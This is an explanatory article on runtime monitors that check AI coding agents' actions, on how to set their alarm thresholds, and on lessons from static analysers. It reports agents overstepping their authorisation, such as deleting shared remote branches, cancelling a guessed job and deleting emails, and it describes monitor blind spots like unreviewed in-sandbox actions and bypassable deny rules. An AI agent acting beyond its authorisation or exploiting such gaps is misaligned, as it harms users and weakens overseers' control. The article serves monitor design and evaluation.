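# Precision and recall tradeoffs for runtime monitors of agent behavior

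## How an action monitor works and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network. It reads the result of each action and then picks its next step. An action monitor is a program or a second model that judges each action while the agent works, and allows, flags or blocks it. Such monitors are now common. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has used one by default in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

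Every monitor makes two kinds of mistakes. It sometimes raises an alarm over a harmless action and sometimes lets a harmful one through. Tuning a given monitor to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually produces more of the other, so somebody has to choose a balance.

### Where a monitor can sit

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and then clean up the project. The agent reads a dozen files, edits two, runs the tests and deletes an old build folder. Then it lists the branches (parallel versions of the code) on the team's shared server and writes a command to delete all the ones that look abandoned. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts a case much like this from Anthropic's internal incident log. The user had asked the agent to clean up old branches and may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

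The best time to catch that command is before it runs. Claude Code lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists one such point, PreToolUse, just before a tool call executes. A hook there can block the call, which preserves the branches. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can look for another way to do the job.

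A monitor can ask an agent to reconsider a call instead of refusing it outright. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, uses a monitor that intercepts every proposed tool call and blocks any that breaks an explicit rule. The monitor also keeps running totals of the agent's activity. When a call would push a total past a behavioural limit, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies the limit by 1.5 so that the agent does not immediately reach it again. This also gives more room to an agent that really is out of control, which seems to be a drawback of the design.

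A check before an action can block it only if the check runs and finishes in time. In Claude Code, a hook script that exceeds its time limit does not stop the tool call by default, and Anthropic warns that a script with a mistyped file path never runs. A harmful action that gets through in either case counts as a miss, just as if the monitor had misjudged it.

A monitor can also review an agent's requests for permission. Many coding agents work inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach, and must request approval for anything beyond it. Traditionally, a person reviews these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes replacing that person in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a separate agent that receives a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and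 ask the user.

The reviewer's weakness is coverage, because actions that need no permission never reach it. If our agent may write anywhere in the project folder, a harmful edit to a project file goes through unexamined. The feature's developers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it.

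Asking a person to review an action also takes time. If the agent continues in the meantime, the person may reject the action after later steps have already built on it. If the agent stops completely, one doubtful action delays unrelated work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate design problem, and no monitor setting seems to eliminate it.

The last place a monitor can run is after the action. In Claude Code, the PostToolUse hook runs after a tool call has succeeded. A monitor there can send an alert, and someone can restore the branches if a copy exists. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes a similar distinction for human overseers. Synchronous oversight means watching in real time with the power to intervene at once, and asynchronous oversight means reviewing logs or audits periodically. A late alert matters little when someone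 can undo the damage, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if a change becomes irreversible at deployment, a later checkpoint can only document the result.

Late monitors do have the advantage of being able to judge the whole session. For sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data, Anthropic had a model grade how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Both are easier to judge once the session is over.

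### From a score to a decision

Some monitors return a verdict, while others return a risk score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with a spam filter. The filter may rate a message 75% likely to be spam, but the mail program has to put it in one folder or the other, so someone must choose a threshold.

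The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. Anthropic's documentation for hooks gives a short script that searches each shell command for the text `rm -rf`, a common way to delete a folder and everything in it, and denies the command if it finds a match. The documentation's example is `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a temporary build folder. Most programmers would be happy to delete that folder, so blocking the command is probably a false alarm. The script also misses `rm -fr`, which performs the same deletion. A rule like this has no adjustable threshold, so its owner can only rewrite it to cover more or fewer commands.

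A small classifier is a compact model trained to sort text into categories. It is fast, but it can fail badly on text unlike its training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested a system that uses such a classifier on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email. With the classifier active on every type of action, the system blocked 18 of them. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00, because it had been trained on the text of attacks on language models and not on the contents of agent actions. Raising the threshold could not have prevented those 14 blocks, since their scores were already at the maximum. When the system instead sent the problematic action types to a slower evaluator that takes context into account, it blocked none of the 50.

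A probe is a small model that reads another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while producing its output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses probes just before a tool call to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the call is. The monitor then maps these estimates to an outcome such as allow, review or block.

The fourth option is a second language model that reads the user's request, the history so far and the proposed action. *HARDE* (2026) prompts its monitor for a verdict of allow or block, a suspicion score from 0 to 100, a short reason and, if it blocks the action, an instruction to the agent. The approach goes back at least to *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to score an agent's actions from 0 to 100 for safety. Naihin and colleagues tried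 every possible cut-off on their training data and chose 68.

If a language model returns only a verdict, the wording of its instructions acts somewhat like a threshold. Anthropic tells the fast first stage of its Claude Code monitor to "err on the side of blocking". Softer wording would act much like a higher threshold, though the setting would not be a number.

### Four outcomes and four rates

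In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm if the score is above 50. Each action falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was harmful and whether it raised an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Harmful action | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless action | 198 (false alarm) | 9,702 (rightly passed) | 9,900 |
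| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. Here it catches 80 out of 100, so recall is 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%. Some developers, including Anthropic, report this as the false negative rate.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags or blocks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

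The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. When there are 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, a monitor with a false positive rate of 2% can still be wrong in seven out of ten alarms, because it raises about two false alarms for each harmful action. Precision therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all judged actions that are harmful, and falls as harm gets rarer. Naihin and colleagues measured a precision of 82.1% and a recall of 98.3% on a dataset in which they had replaced 30% of the agent's ordinary outputs with unsafe or off-task ones. Precision would have been lower on a real stream of actions, where harm is rarer.

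Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is close to useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99%, higher than the 97.8% scored by the monitor in the table.

Real deployments rarely yield a full table. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. The reviewer therefore stopped about 1% of the actions it judged and 0.07% of all actions. These counts aren't enough to calculate recall or precision because they don't show which actions were harmful. The 713 approved actions could have included no harmful ones, or a dozen. To estimate recall, the developers tested the reviewer on synthetic cases with known answers. It denied 90.3% of those that imitated overeager actions, in which an agent trying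 to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

### Moving the threshold

We can use the same monitor and the same 10,000 actions and change only the threshold, first lowering it from 50 to 30, then raising it to 80.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 80% | 2% | 29% |
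| 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 71% |

Lowering the threshold to 30 catches 15 more harmful actions but adds 792 false alarms, about 53 for each extra catch. Raising it to 80 removes 178 false alarms but misses 30 more harmful actions, or about six fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the table does not show.

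Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so recall and the false positive rate either fall or stay the same. Precision rises only if the removed alarms were wrong more often than the remaining ones, which is usually the case.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor at four thresholds on recorded runs of a real coding agent. The monitor raised an alarm when the agent's "cycle rate", a measure of going round in loops, passed the threshold. Raising the threshold increased precision but reduced recall. At the lowest threshold, recall was 85.2% and precision was 86.4%. The next two gave 65.3% recall with 90.5% precision, and 38.9% recall with 95.6% precision. At the highest, precision was 100% and recall was 11.3%. The monitor was predicting failed tasks, not harm, and its precision is less impressive than it looks because 1,666 of the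 2,000 runs failed. Flagging every run would have given a precision of about 83%.

A monitor's operating point is its recall and false positive rate at a chosen threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 50 gives a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the operating points for all possible thresholds, with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, and ends in the top right, where everything does. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between the two corners.

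Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve of recall against false positive rate. A better monitor, perhaps one with more context or with training data closer to the actions it judges, shifts the curve so that recall is higher at the same false positive rate. Recall alone is therefore a very poor measure of quality, since a monitor that blocks every action has 100% recall.

The two kinds of change often happen together. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding a second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flagged, lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% and raises the miss rate to 17%. These figures describe two different monitors rather than two points on one curve, because the second stage reasons at length before it decides and the first does not. They therefore don't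 show how the first stage would have done with a stricter setting. The miss rates are also based on only 52 actions.

Researchers often summarize the whole curve with one number, the area under it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It is a poor guide to performance at any single threshold because it averages over all of them, including many that would produce more alarms than an operator could handle. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent that had read planted malicious instructions and found an area of 0.92. But at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the instructions in at least one of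 ten attempts. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so this result is provisional.

The people who receive a monitor's warnings influence whether its designers favour precision or recall. When OpenAI deployed a model that reviews its programmers' code, it accepted modestly lower recall for the sake of precision, reasoning that users bypass a noisy system. Static analysers, which examine program code without running it and warn of likely faults, had already run into the same problem. They are a useful comparison for action monitors because they too send uncertain warnings to busy people, and programmers have had decades to decide how to respond to those warnings.

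## Why developers ignored or abandoned static analysers

Many programmers ignore the static analysers available to them, even though these tools need few resources to run and find real faults, such as a line that uses a value without checking whether it is empty. Researchers have asked programmers why, and several companies have published accounts of their own failed attempts to use the tools.

### What programmers complained about

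*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews with 20 developers, each lasting about 40 to 60 minutes. Sixteen were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The interviewers asked about past experience with analysers, had most of the developers run one and talk through the results, and then invited them to design a better tool. They then sorted the remarks by topic and counted how many developers commented negatively or positively on each.

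| Topic | Negative comments | Positive comments |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Understanding the results | 19 | 10 |
| Customising the tool | 17 | 3 |
| Fit with the developer's workflow | 15 | 7 |
| The tool's output | 14 | 7 |
| Support for teamwork | 9 | 7 |

Johnson and colleagues grouped false positives with long lists of warnings in no useful order, as problems with the tool's output, and did not count false positives separately. Some developers thought false positives would be less of a burden if the tools presented their results better. One recalled a long list from FindBugs, a popular analyser for Java, that gave no context and seemed like "a bunch of junk to sift through".

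The most common complaint, made by 19 of the 20 developers, was that warnings came with too little explanation. This is hard to separate from the problem of false positives, because a developer who can't see why something is a problem can't easily tell whether the warning is wrong. Many of the complaints about customisation were about getting rid of warnings. Developers wanted to set a single warning aside for later, but often could only switch off a whole category, and one was afraid he would forget to switch it back on. Several developers also disliked having to leave their usual screen to see the results, and one said that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it".

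The study interviewed only twenty people, too few to rank causes. All of them had used analysers and thought they were beneficial, so the study is better evidence of what annoys users than of why people stop using analysers. The interviewers also outlined their research goals at the start of each session, which may have prompted some of the complaints.

For *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2024), Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold read 89 papers about analysers that look for security flaws. Over two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. But this count measures how often researchers mention the problem, and a paper that repeats an older complaint may count as much as one that investigated it. Wadhams and colleagues leave the severity of each problem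 to future work. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) repeats this count, so it isn't independent support.

### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google tried three times to make FindBugs part of its programmers' daily work. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how each attempt failed.

In 2006 a small team began running FindBugs every night over the company's whole codebase and showing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow and telling new warnings from old ones was distracting.

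The team then sorted the new warnings by hand after each nightly run and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 Google held a company-wide "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers worked through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. At least 1,106 of the bug reports therefore led to no fix.

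False positives alone probably don't explain these numbers, because an engineer had reviewed each of the 1,746 warnings and thought it worth reporting. The team concluded that many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs but a significant fraction were not important enough to fix, and that sorting warnings by hand could not keep up at Google's scale.

For the third attempt, the team moved the warnings into code review, where a colleague reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. FindBugs ran automatically on the change and posted its warnings as comments. Developers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by confidence level. Google dropped this arrangement when it replaced its review software in 2011. Developers had lost trust in the tool because of warnings they saw no reason to act on, and their personal settings meant that teammates saw different warnings.

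*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that, where settings were personal, some developers gave up on a tool after discovering that their teammates kept adding code that triggered its warnings. It also notes that FindBugs comments were sometimes late or out of date. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

### Effective false positives

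From this experience, Google's engineers defined a warning as an effective false positive if the person who saw it took no positive action, whether or not the warning was correct. This distinction matters for any system that raises alarms.

Google does not count a wrong warning as an effective false positive if it leads the programmer to improve the code. For example, when a programmer uses a command with an ambiguous name to check whether a table contains a certain value, an analyser at Google warns that they probably meant to search for a key, the label under which the table stores a value. If the programmer did mean the value, the warning is wrong, but it still improves the code if they switch to a command with a clearer name. A warning that identifies a real fault can also be an effective false positive, because the programmer did not understand it.

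In 2014, programmers at Google kept mistaking correct warnings from one check for false alarms. The check covered a function that inserts values into a text template. Such functions usually accept several kinds of placeholder, such as `%d` for a whole number, but this one accepts only `%s`. A programmer who wrote two `%d` placeholders and supplied two values would get a warning about too many values, count two of each, and conclude that the check was broken. Somebody reported the check as wrong about once a week, and every report was mistaken. The reports stopped after the team that wrote the check changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`.

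The new message did not change which code the check flagged, so the check's precision and recall, in the ordinary sense, stayed the same. Raising a threshold would have been the wrong remedy because it would have suppressed correct warnings. Sadowski and colleagues report that 75% of the bug reports users filed about another of Google's analysers also came from misreading its messages.

The weakness of effective false positives as a concept is that they combine several different failures. People ignore some warnings because they are wrong, and others because they are unclear, trivial or would take too much work to fix. A high rate of effective false positives shows that a tool is wasting people's time, but not why.

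### Google's two standards

Google's later tools followed one standard for checks that stop a programmer's work and another for checks that only comment on it.

The strict standard applies to compiler checks. Google's engineers had found that programmers ignored compiler warnings, so they made these checks raise errors, which break the build until the programmer fixes them. Each check must produce no effective false positives, report problems that are easy to understand and fix, and cover only correctness, not style. Before enabling a check, the team fixes every existing instance in the codebase so that old code doesn't break anyone's build.

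In code review, a check is allowed up to 10% effective false positives, because programmers expect imperfect feedback there and can decline it. Similarly, a monitor that only alerts somebody can have more false positives than one that blocks an agent.

These percentages are shares of warnings, so a limit of 10% corresponds to a precision of at least 90% if we count every effective false positive as a wrong alarm. Writers on static analysis often call the share of wrong warnings the "false positive rate", which differs from the rate defined above for action monitors. The invented monitor in the first table had a false positive rate of 2%, but 71% of its alarms were false, so it would have fallen far short of Google's standard for code review.

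*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says in a footnote that the first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". It adds that the limit seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff for similar systems at other companies. This is some evidence that a 10% limit works, but it is no evidence that a 15% limit would fail.

Google enforces the limit with buttons. Each comment in code review has a "Not useful" button, and a reviewer can press "Please fix" to ask the programmer to deal with the warning. If the analyser suggests a correction, the programmer can apply it with a click. Sadowski and colleagues define an analyser's not-useful rate as

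"Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

In 2015 Google put an analyser on probation if its rate reached 10%, requiring its developer to show progress, and might switch it off at once above 25%. By 2018 the stated rule was stricter, and the team would disable any analyser above 10% until its developer improved it. In practice the team rarely had to disable one permanently. The threat seems to have worked mainly by making analyser developers care about complaints.

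According to Google's later account, the overall rate of effective false positives is just below 5%. In January 2018, users clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and applied about 3,000 fixes. "Not useful" clicks were about 3% of the total, which suggests a similar rate.

Clicks are a poor match for the definition, though. A programmer who reads a warning and ignores it has produced an effective false positive but has clicked nothing, so the warning never enters the formula. Many warnings could be missing for this reason. In 2015 the system produced about 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 drew a "Please fix" and 48 a "Not useful". Most of the others never appeared on screen because they concerned lines the programmer had not changed, and Google could not measure how many people had seen the rest. The formula also misses useful warnings, which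 skews the result in the opposite direction, because programmers fix many problems before a reviewer can click. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal for "developer annoyance", and the clicks are evidence of little more than that.

### How many false warnings people accept

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what Coverity learned from selling a static analyser to about 700 customers. In the company's experience, problems easily arise when more than 30% of reports are false. People ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false ones. Users who distrust the tool then label complicated but real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports from its stable checks. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it typically chose fewer false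 alarms.

The order of the warnings mattered as well as their average quality. If the first three or so reports were false, people tended to dismiss the tool. A single obviously silly false alarm could also do disproportionate damage, because it gave anyone in the company who had opposed the purchase an argument against it.

Like Google, Coverity found that customers called correct reports false. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array, and after a heated argument he proposed that they agree to disagree. Coverity responded to such confusion by giving up some analyses entirely. For many years it did not check for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Finding these errors was not too difficult, but explaining them to many users was, so the company accepted more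 missed errors.

Some customers were unhappy even about correct warnings that they understood. One company had fixed about 1,200 of roughly 2,400 reported errors, then upgraded to a newer version of the tool, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the upgrade seemed to undo his team's work and partly because the old version had missed so many errors.

Coverity's 30% figure is a judgement from experience, and as a seller the company had commercial reasons to worry about false alarms in particular. Its salespeople presented the results to potential customers within hours of running the tool, so customers saw any false alarms from the start. Bessey and colleagues call missed errors "invisible", although they admit exceptions. Some potential customers planted bugs to test the tool, and many checked whether it caught important bugs from their past.

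Companies do not agree on the limit for false positives. Sadowski and colleagues wrote that Google's 10% limit matched Coverity's, but Bessey and colleagues had earlier given Coverity's target as below 20%. Perhaps Coverity tightened its target in between. Nobody seems to have found a sharp threshold at which users start ignoring warnings.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 replies. The survey asked for the largest share of false results they would tolerate. Ninety per cent would accept a tool with 5% false results, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for a share no higher than 15–20%. That limit seems lenient, since more than half of the respondents would reject a tool at 15%.

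Christakis and Bird also asked developers in their survey what made analysers painful to use. The top answer was that the wrong checks were on by default, followed by bad warning messages and then too many false positives. "Misses too many issues" came second from last among 15 options. They conclude that developers care much more about false positives than about missed issues.

Answers to another question in the same survey cast doubt on this. When developers had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more real issues and put up with the false positives. Developers probably list false alarms so often as an annoyance because they see every one but rarely learn of a miss. They may do so even if they would gladly accept more false alarms to catch more bugs.

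Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used an analyser and then stopped. Of these, 24% said their team's policy no longer required it, 21% could not find an analyser that fitted their needs, and 18% had moved to a team or company that did not use one. Half of those who could not find a suitable analyser blamed their programming language. False positives may have contributed to some of these answers, but they were not among the main reasons people gave. Current users' complaints support the survey's claim that high false positive rates lead to disuse better than former users' answers do.

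### The same analyser at a different moment

Most of this evidence can't separate the effect of false positives from other reasons people ignore warnings, because noisy tools were often badly placed and badly worded too. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Facebook came closer to separating them with an analyser called Infer.

At first, Infer ran once a night over the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app. Its team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed it had reduced false positives to less than 20% of reports, but developers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned.

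The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its findings as code review comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%. According to Distefano and colleagues, the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations for why programmers tended to ignore reports delivered outside code review. A report that arrives in the middle of other work forces a programmer to switch problems, whereas a programmer in code review is already thinking about the code. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the right person, but the programmer responsible for old code may have moved to other work or left the company.

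This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly trial involved only a few dozen reports, and the false positive rate was an estimate. The reports also differed, because in code review Infer normally showed only the problems that a change had introduced. Programmers have good reason to leave an old fault alone if the software has been running without visible trouble. Still, the jump in the fix rate from almost zero to over 70% is too large to attribute to chance, and a change in false positives does not explain it.

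Google saw a smaller effect of the same kind. Its engineers surveyed developers who had hit a compile error in new code and others who had received a fix for the same problem in existing code. The developers considered 74% of the issues in new code "real problems", but only 21% of those in existing code. Some of the gap is real, because testing and review tend to remove the worst instances before code goes into use.

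Good timing is not always enough to make a noisy tool acceptable, however. Google's third attempt with FindBugs also put warnings into code review, and developers still lost confidence in it. Good placement seems necessary for a tool that people use by choice, but it does not make them accept warnings they consider pointless.

### Users who put up with noise

Some people do read noisy warnings. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he worked on static analysers as a graduate student, researchers assumed nobody would use an analyser with many false positives. By 2017 he was surprised by how many people in various projects were working through "reams of false positives" in case a few were real. He quotes a user of one very expensive tool who complained that it missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code, apparently at random, but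 still thought it worthwhile if it caught bugs that people had missed.

O'Callahan offers this as an impression and isn't sure what changed. A reader who believed he recognised the tool agreed about its behaviour and called it "the bane of my existence", so "tolerance" may overstate how willingly developers accepted it. Still, the observation is evidence against a general rule that people stop reading warnings once most of them are false.

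The severity of a missed fault explains some of the exceptions. Facebook accepts more false positives from analyses that look for security and privacy faults than from those that look for crashes. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sends the most reliable kinds of warning straight to the programmer as comments in code review. Less certain ones go to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to block the change. The noisiest stay on a list that security engineers can search when they review a project. This lets Facebook keep recall high without showing every alarm to every programmer, but it requires specialists who read alarms as part of their job.

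Developers are more patient with warnings they find valuable. Facebook's analysis for concurrency errors had a fix rate of about 50%, lower than the 70% for Infer's earlier checks, but developers told the team they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to track down by other means.

Recent reviews weakly support a distinction between security tools and other analysers. Umann and Porkoláb (2025), in *Why do or why don’t software developers use static analysis tools?*, reviewed six studies of developers, published between 2013 and 2024, and found that false positives and poor warning messages were the leading causes of dissatisfaction. In the newest study, a survey answered by 175 users of security analysers, most left their tool's settings alone, but those who changed them more often switched checks on than off. Umann and Porkoláb take this as a sign that security users prefer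 fewer misses. The evidence is indirect, since someone who enables a check may expect it to be accurate.

They contrast this with general analysers, for which they say numerous studies, including the Microsoft survey, found a preference for fewer false positives. But the Microsoft developers split almost exactly in half when they had to choose, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

Interviews with practitioners are consistent with the survey of security users. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) took the title of their study of security analysers from one participant's remark about misses, "False negative - that one is going to kill you". One remark can't show how common the view is, but people would probably not say the same about a tool that checks spelling in code comments, where a miss does little harm.

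Two studies suggest that security analysers are less noisy than several of these discussions assume. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) tested ways of finding security flaws in a Java application and found that static analysers raised fewer false positives than expected. It questions why people still see false positives as the problem. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) compared eight security analysers. Half raised no false alarms, but most had a median recall below 0.5, so they typically missed more flaws than they caught. On these results, the main weakness of such tools is low recall.

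The results may not carry over to other code. On a different benchmark, an analyser produced 560 false positives, which *QASecClaw* (2026) cut to 64 by using language models to check the warnings. But if some tools are more accurate than their reputation suggests, users may be calling warnings false for the reasons that Google and Coverity observed. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) summarises research on why programmers add instructions to their code to silence warnings. The reasons include false positives, imprecise messages, a badly configured analyser and code that came from somebody else.

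### The argument for favouring precision

The history of static analysers suggests an argument about how to set an action monitor. It has four premises:

1. People abandon tools whose warnings mostly waste their time.
2. False positives are the main cause.
3. People receive alarms about agents in the same way as they receive warnings from analysers.
4. Somebody catches what the tool misses later on, or the miss costs little.

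If all four hold, monitors should favour precision, even at some cost in recall.

When people are free to choose, they mostly do abandon tools that waste their time, in the sense that they stop paying attention to them. Facebook's developers ignored the nightly reports Infer sent them but did not remove the tool. This may be worse than removing it, because the company can go on believing that it has a working safeguard. The pattern is much less true of people whose job is to read warnings, and of faults serious enough to justify a long search.

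No study here shows that incorrect warnings are the main reason developers ignored or abandoned static analysers. Enough of them can ruin a tool, as Coverity found, but they are one cause among several. Infer's fix rate rose from almost zero to over 70% with the same false positive rate, and Google's engineers left more than a thousand warnings unfixed after filing bug reports for them. If "false positives" means effective false positives, the claim that they are the main cause is nearly true by definition, because every warning that developers ignore counts as one.

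Raising the alarm threshold doesn't help when people ignore correct alarms because they can't understand them, or because the alarms reach the wrong person a week late. A designer who raises the threshold without finding out why people ignore the alarms may lose recall and still have alarms that nobody reads.

Studies of programmers can't settle the other two premises. A programmer can often keep working without answering an analyser's warning, and the code it concerns will usually still be there tomorrow, whereas some monitors stop an agent until a person replies. A bug that an analyser misses must still get past tests and a human reviewer before it reaches users, but an agent's action may face no such later check. If a command deletes the only copy of a team's branches, catching the mistake the next day won't restore them.

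## What counts as a false alarm or a miss when an agent acts

Calculating recall, precision and the false positive rate requires a correct label for every action. The table of 10,000 actions was invented, so the 100 harmful ones were known from the start. With real actions, a person, a fixed rule or another model has to decide which are harmful, and the command alone rarely provides enough information. For example, `git push origin --delete old-login` removes the branch `old-login` from a shared server, which is right if the user asked for it but a serious overreach if the user asked only for a list of old branches.

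Whether an agent should have deleted a branch depends on what its user wanted and said. Static analysers have less of this problem. For example, the programmer who argued with Coverity about writing past the end of an array was wrong whatever he had intended.

### Two hard cases

In the branch incident from Anthropic's log, the agent was asked to "clean up old branches." It chose branches on the shared server by matching their names against a pattern, then issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed its monitor to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

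Suppose all of those branches were abandoned. Nobody would have lost anything, and the user might have been pleased. Now suppose one of them held the only copy of a colleague's work. The request and the command are the same in both cases, so a monitor that receives only those can't distinguish the cases. Yet if we label by outcome, blocking the command is a false alarm in the first case and a catch in the second.

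In another incident, a user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorised a cancellation, but it was unclear whether that covered this job, which could have belonged to someone else.

Blocking the command is correct under Anthropic's rule even if the agent guessed correctly, though it looks like a false alarm because the user wanted that job cancelled. Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The monitor also can't check the guess. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in the cluster's reply or made it up.

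*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acting on a wrong target, such as canceling the wrong job, from exceeding the scope of the task, such as deleting remote branches when the user meant local ones. Both errors are common when instructions are vague. Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted involved at least one of them.

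### Harm, authorisation and approval

People who call an agent's action "bad" may mean that it did damage, that the user had not authorised it, or that a reviewer would have refused it. These standards often agree, but they can come apart, as in these invented outcomes:

| What happened | Did it do harm? | Had the user authorised it? | Would the user have approved it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Asked to clean up branches, the agent deletes abandoned ones on the server | No | Doubtful | Probably |
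| Asked to cancel a job, the agent cancels a colleague's | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the prompt showed only the job's name |
| Asked to suggest emails to delete, the agent deletes some promotions | No | No | Perhaps |
| Told to delete a named database, the agent does so, and the user later needs it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The email case comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent wrongs its user by overstepping even if nothing of value is lost. They built pairs of simulated tasks in which the unauthorised action did direct harm in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped at similar rates in both, 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without. A benchmark that labels actions by harm would treat the harmless oversteps as acceptable and count a false alarm each time a monitor blocked one.

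Harm also depends on context outside the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and the project's history. The paper also pairs 102 dangerous tasks with harmless twins that have the same request and command. Monitors that judged only the text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. The paper's own monitor, which runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace and checks the effects, let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the harmless twins. The six existing systems tested each let harm through in at least 35.3% of the dangerous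 tasks.

The advantage of using authorisation as the test is that someone can apply it before the damage is done. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys.

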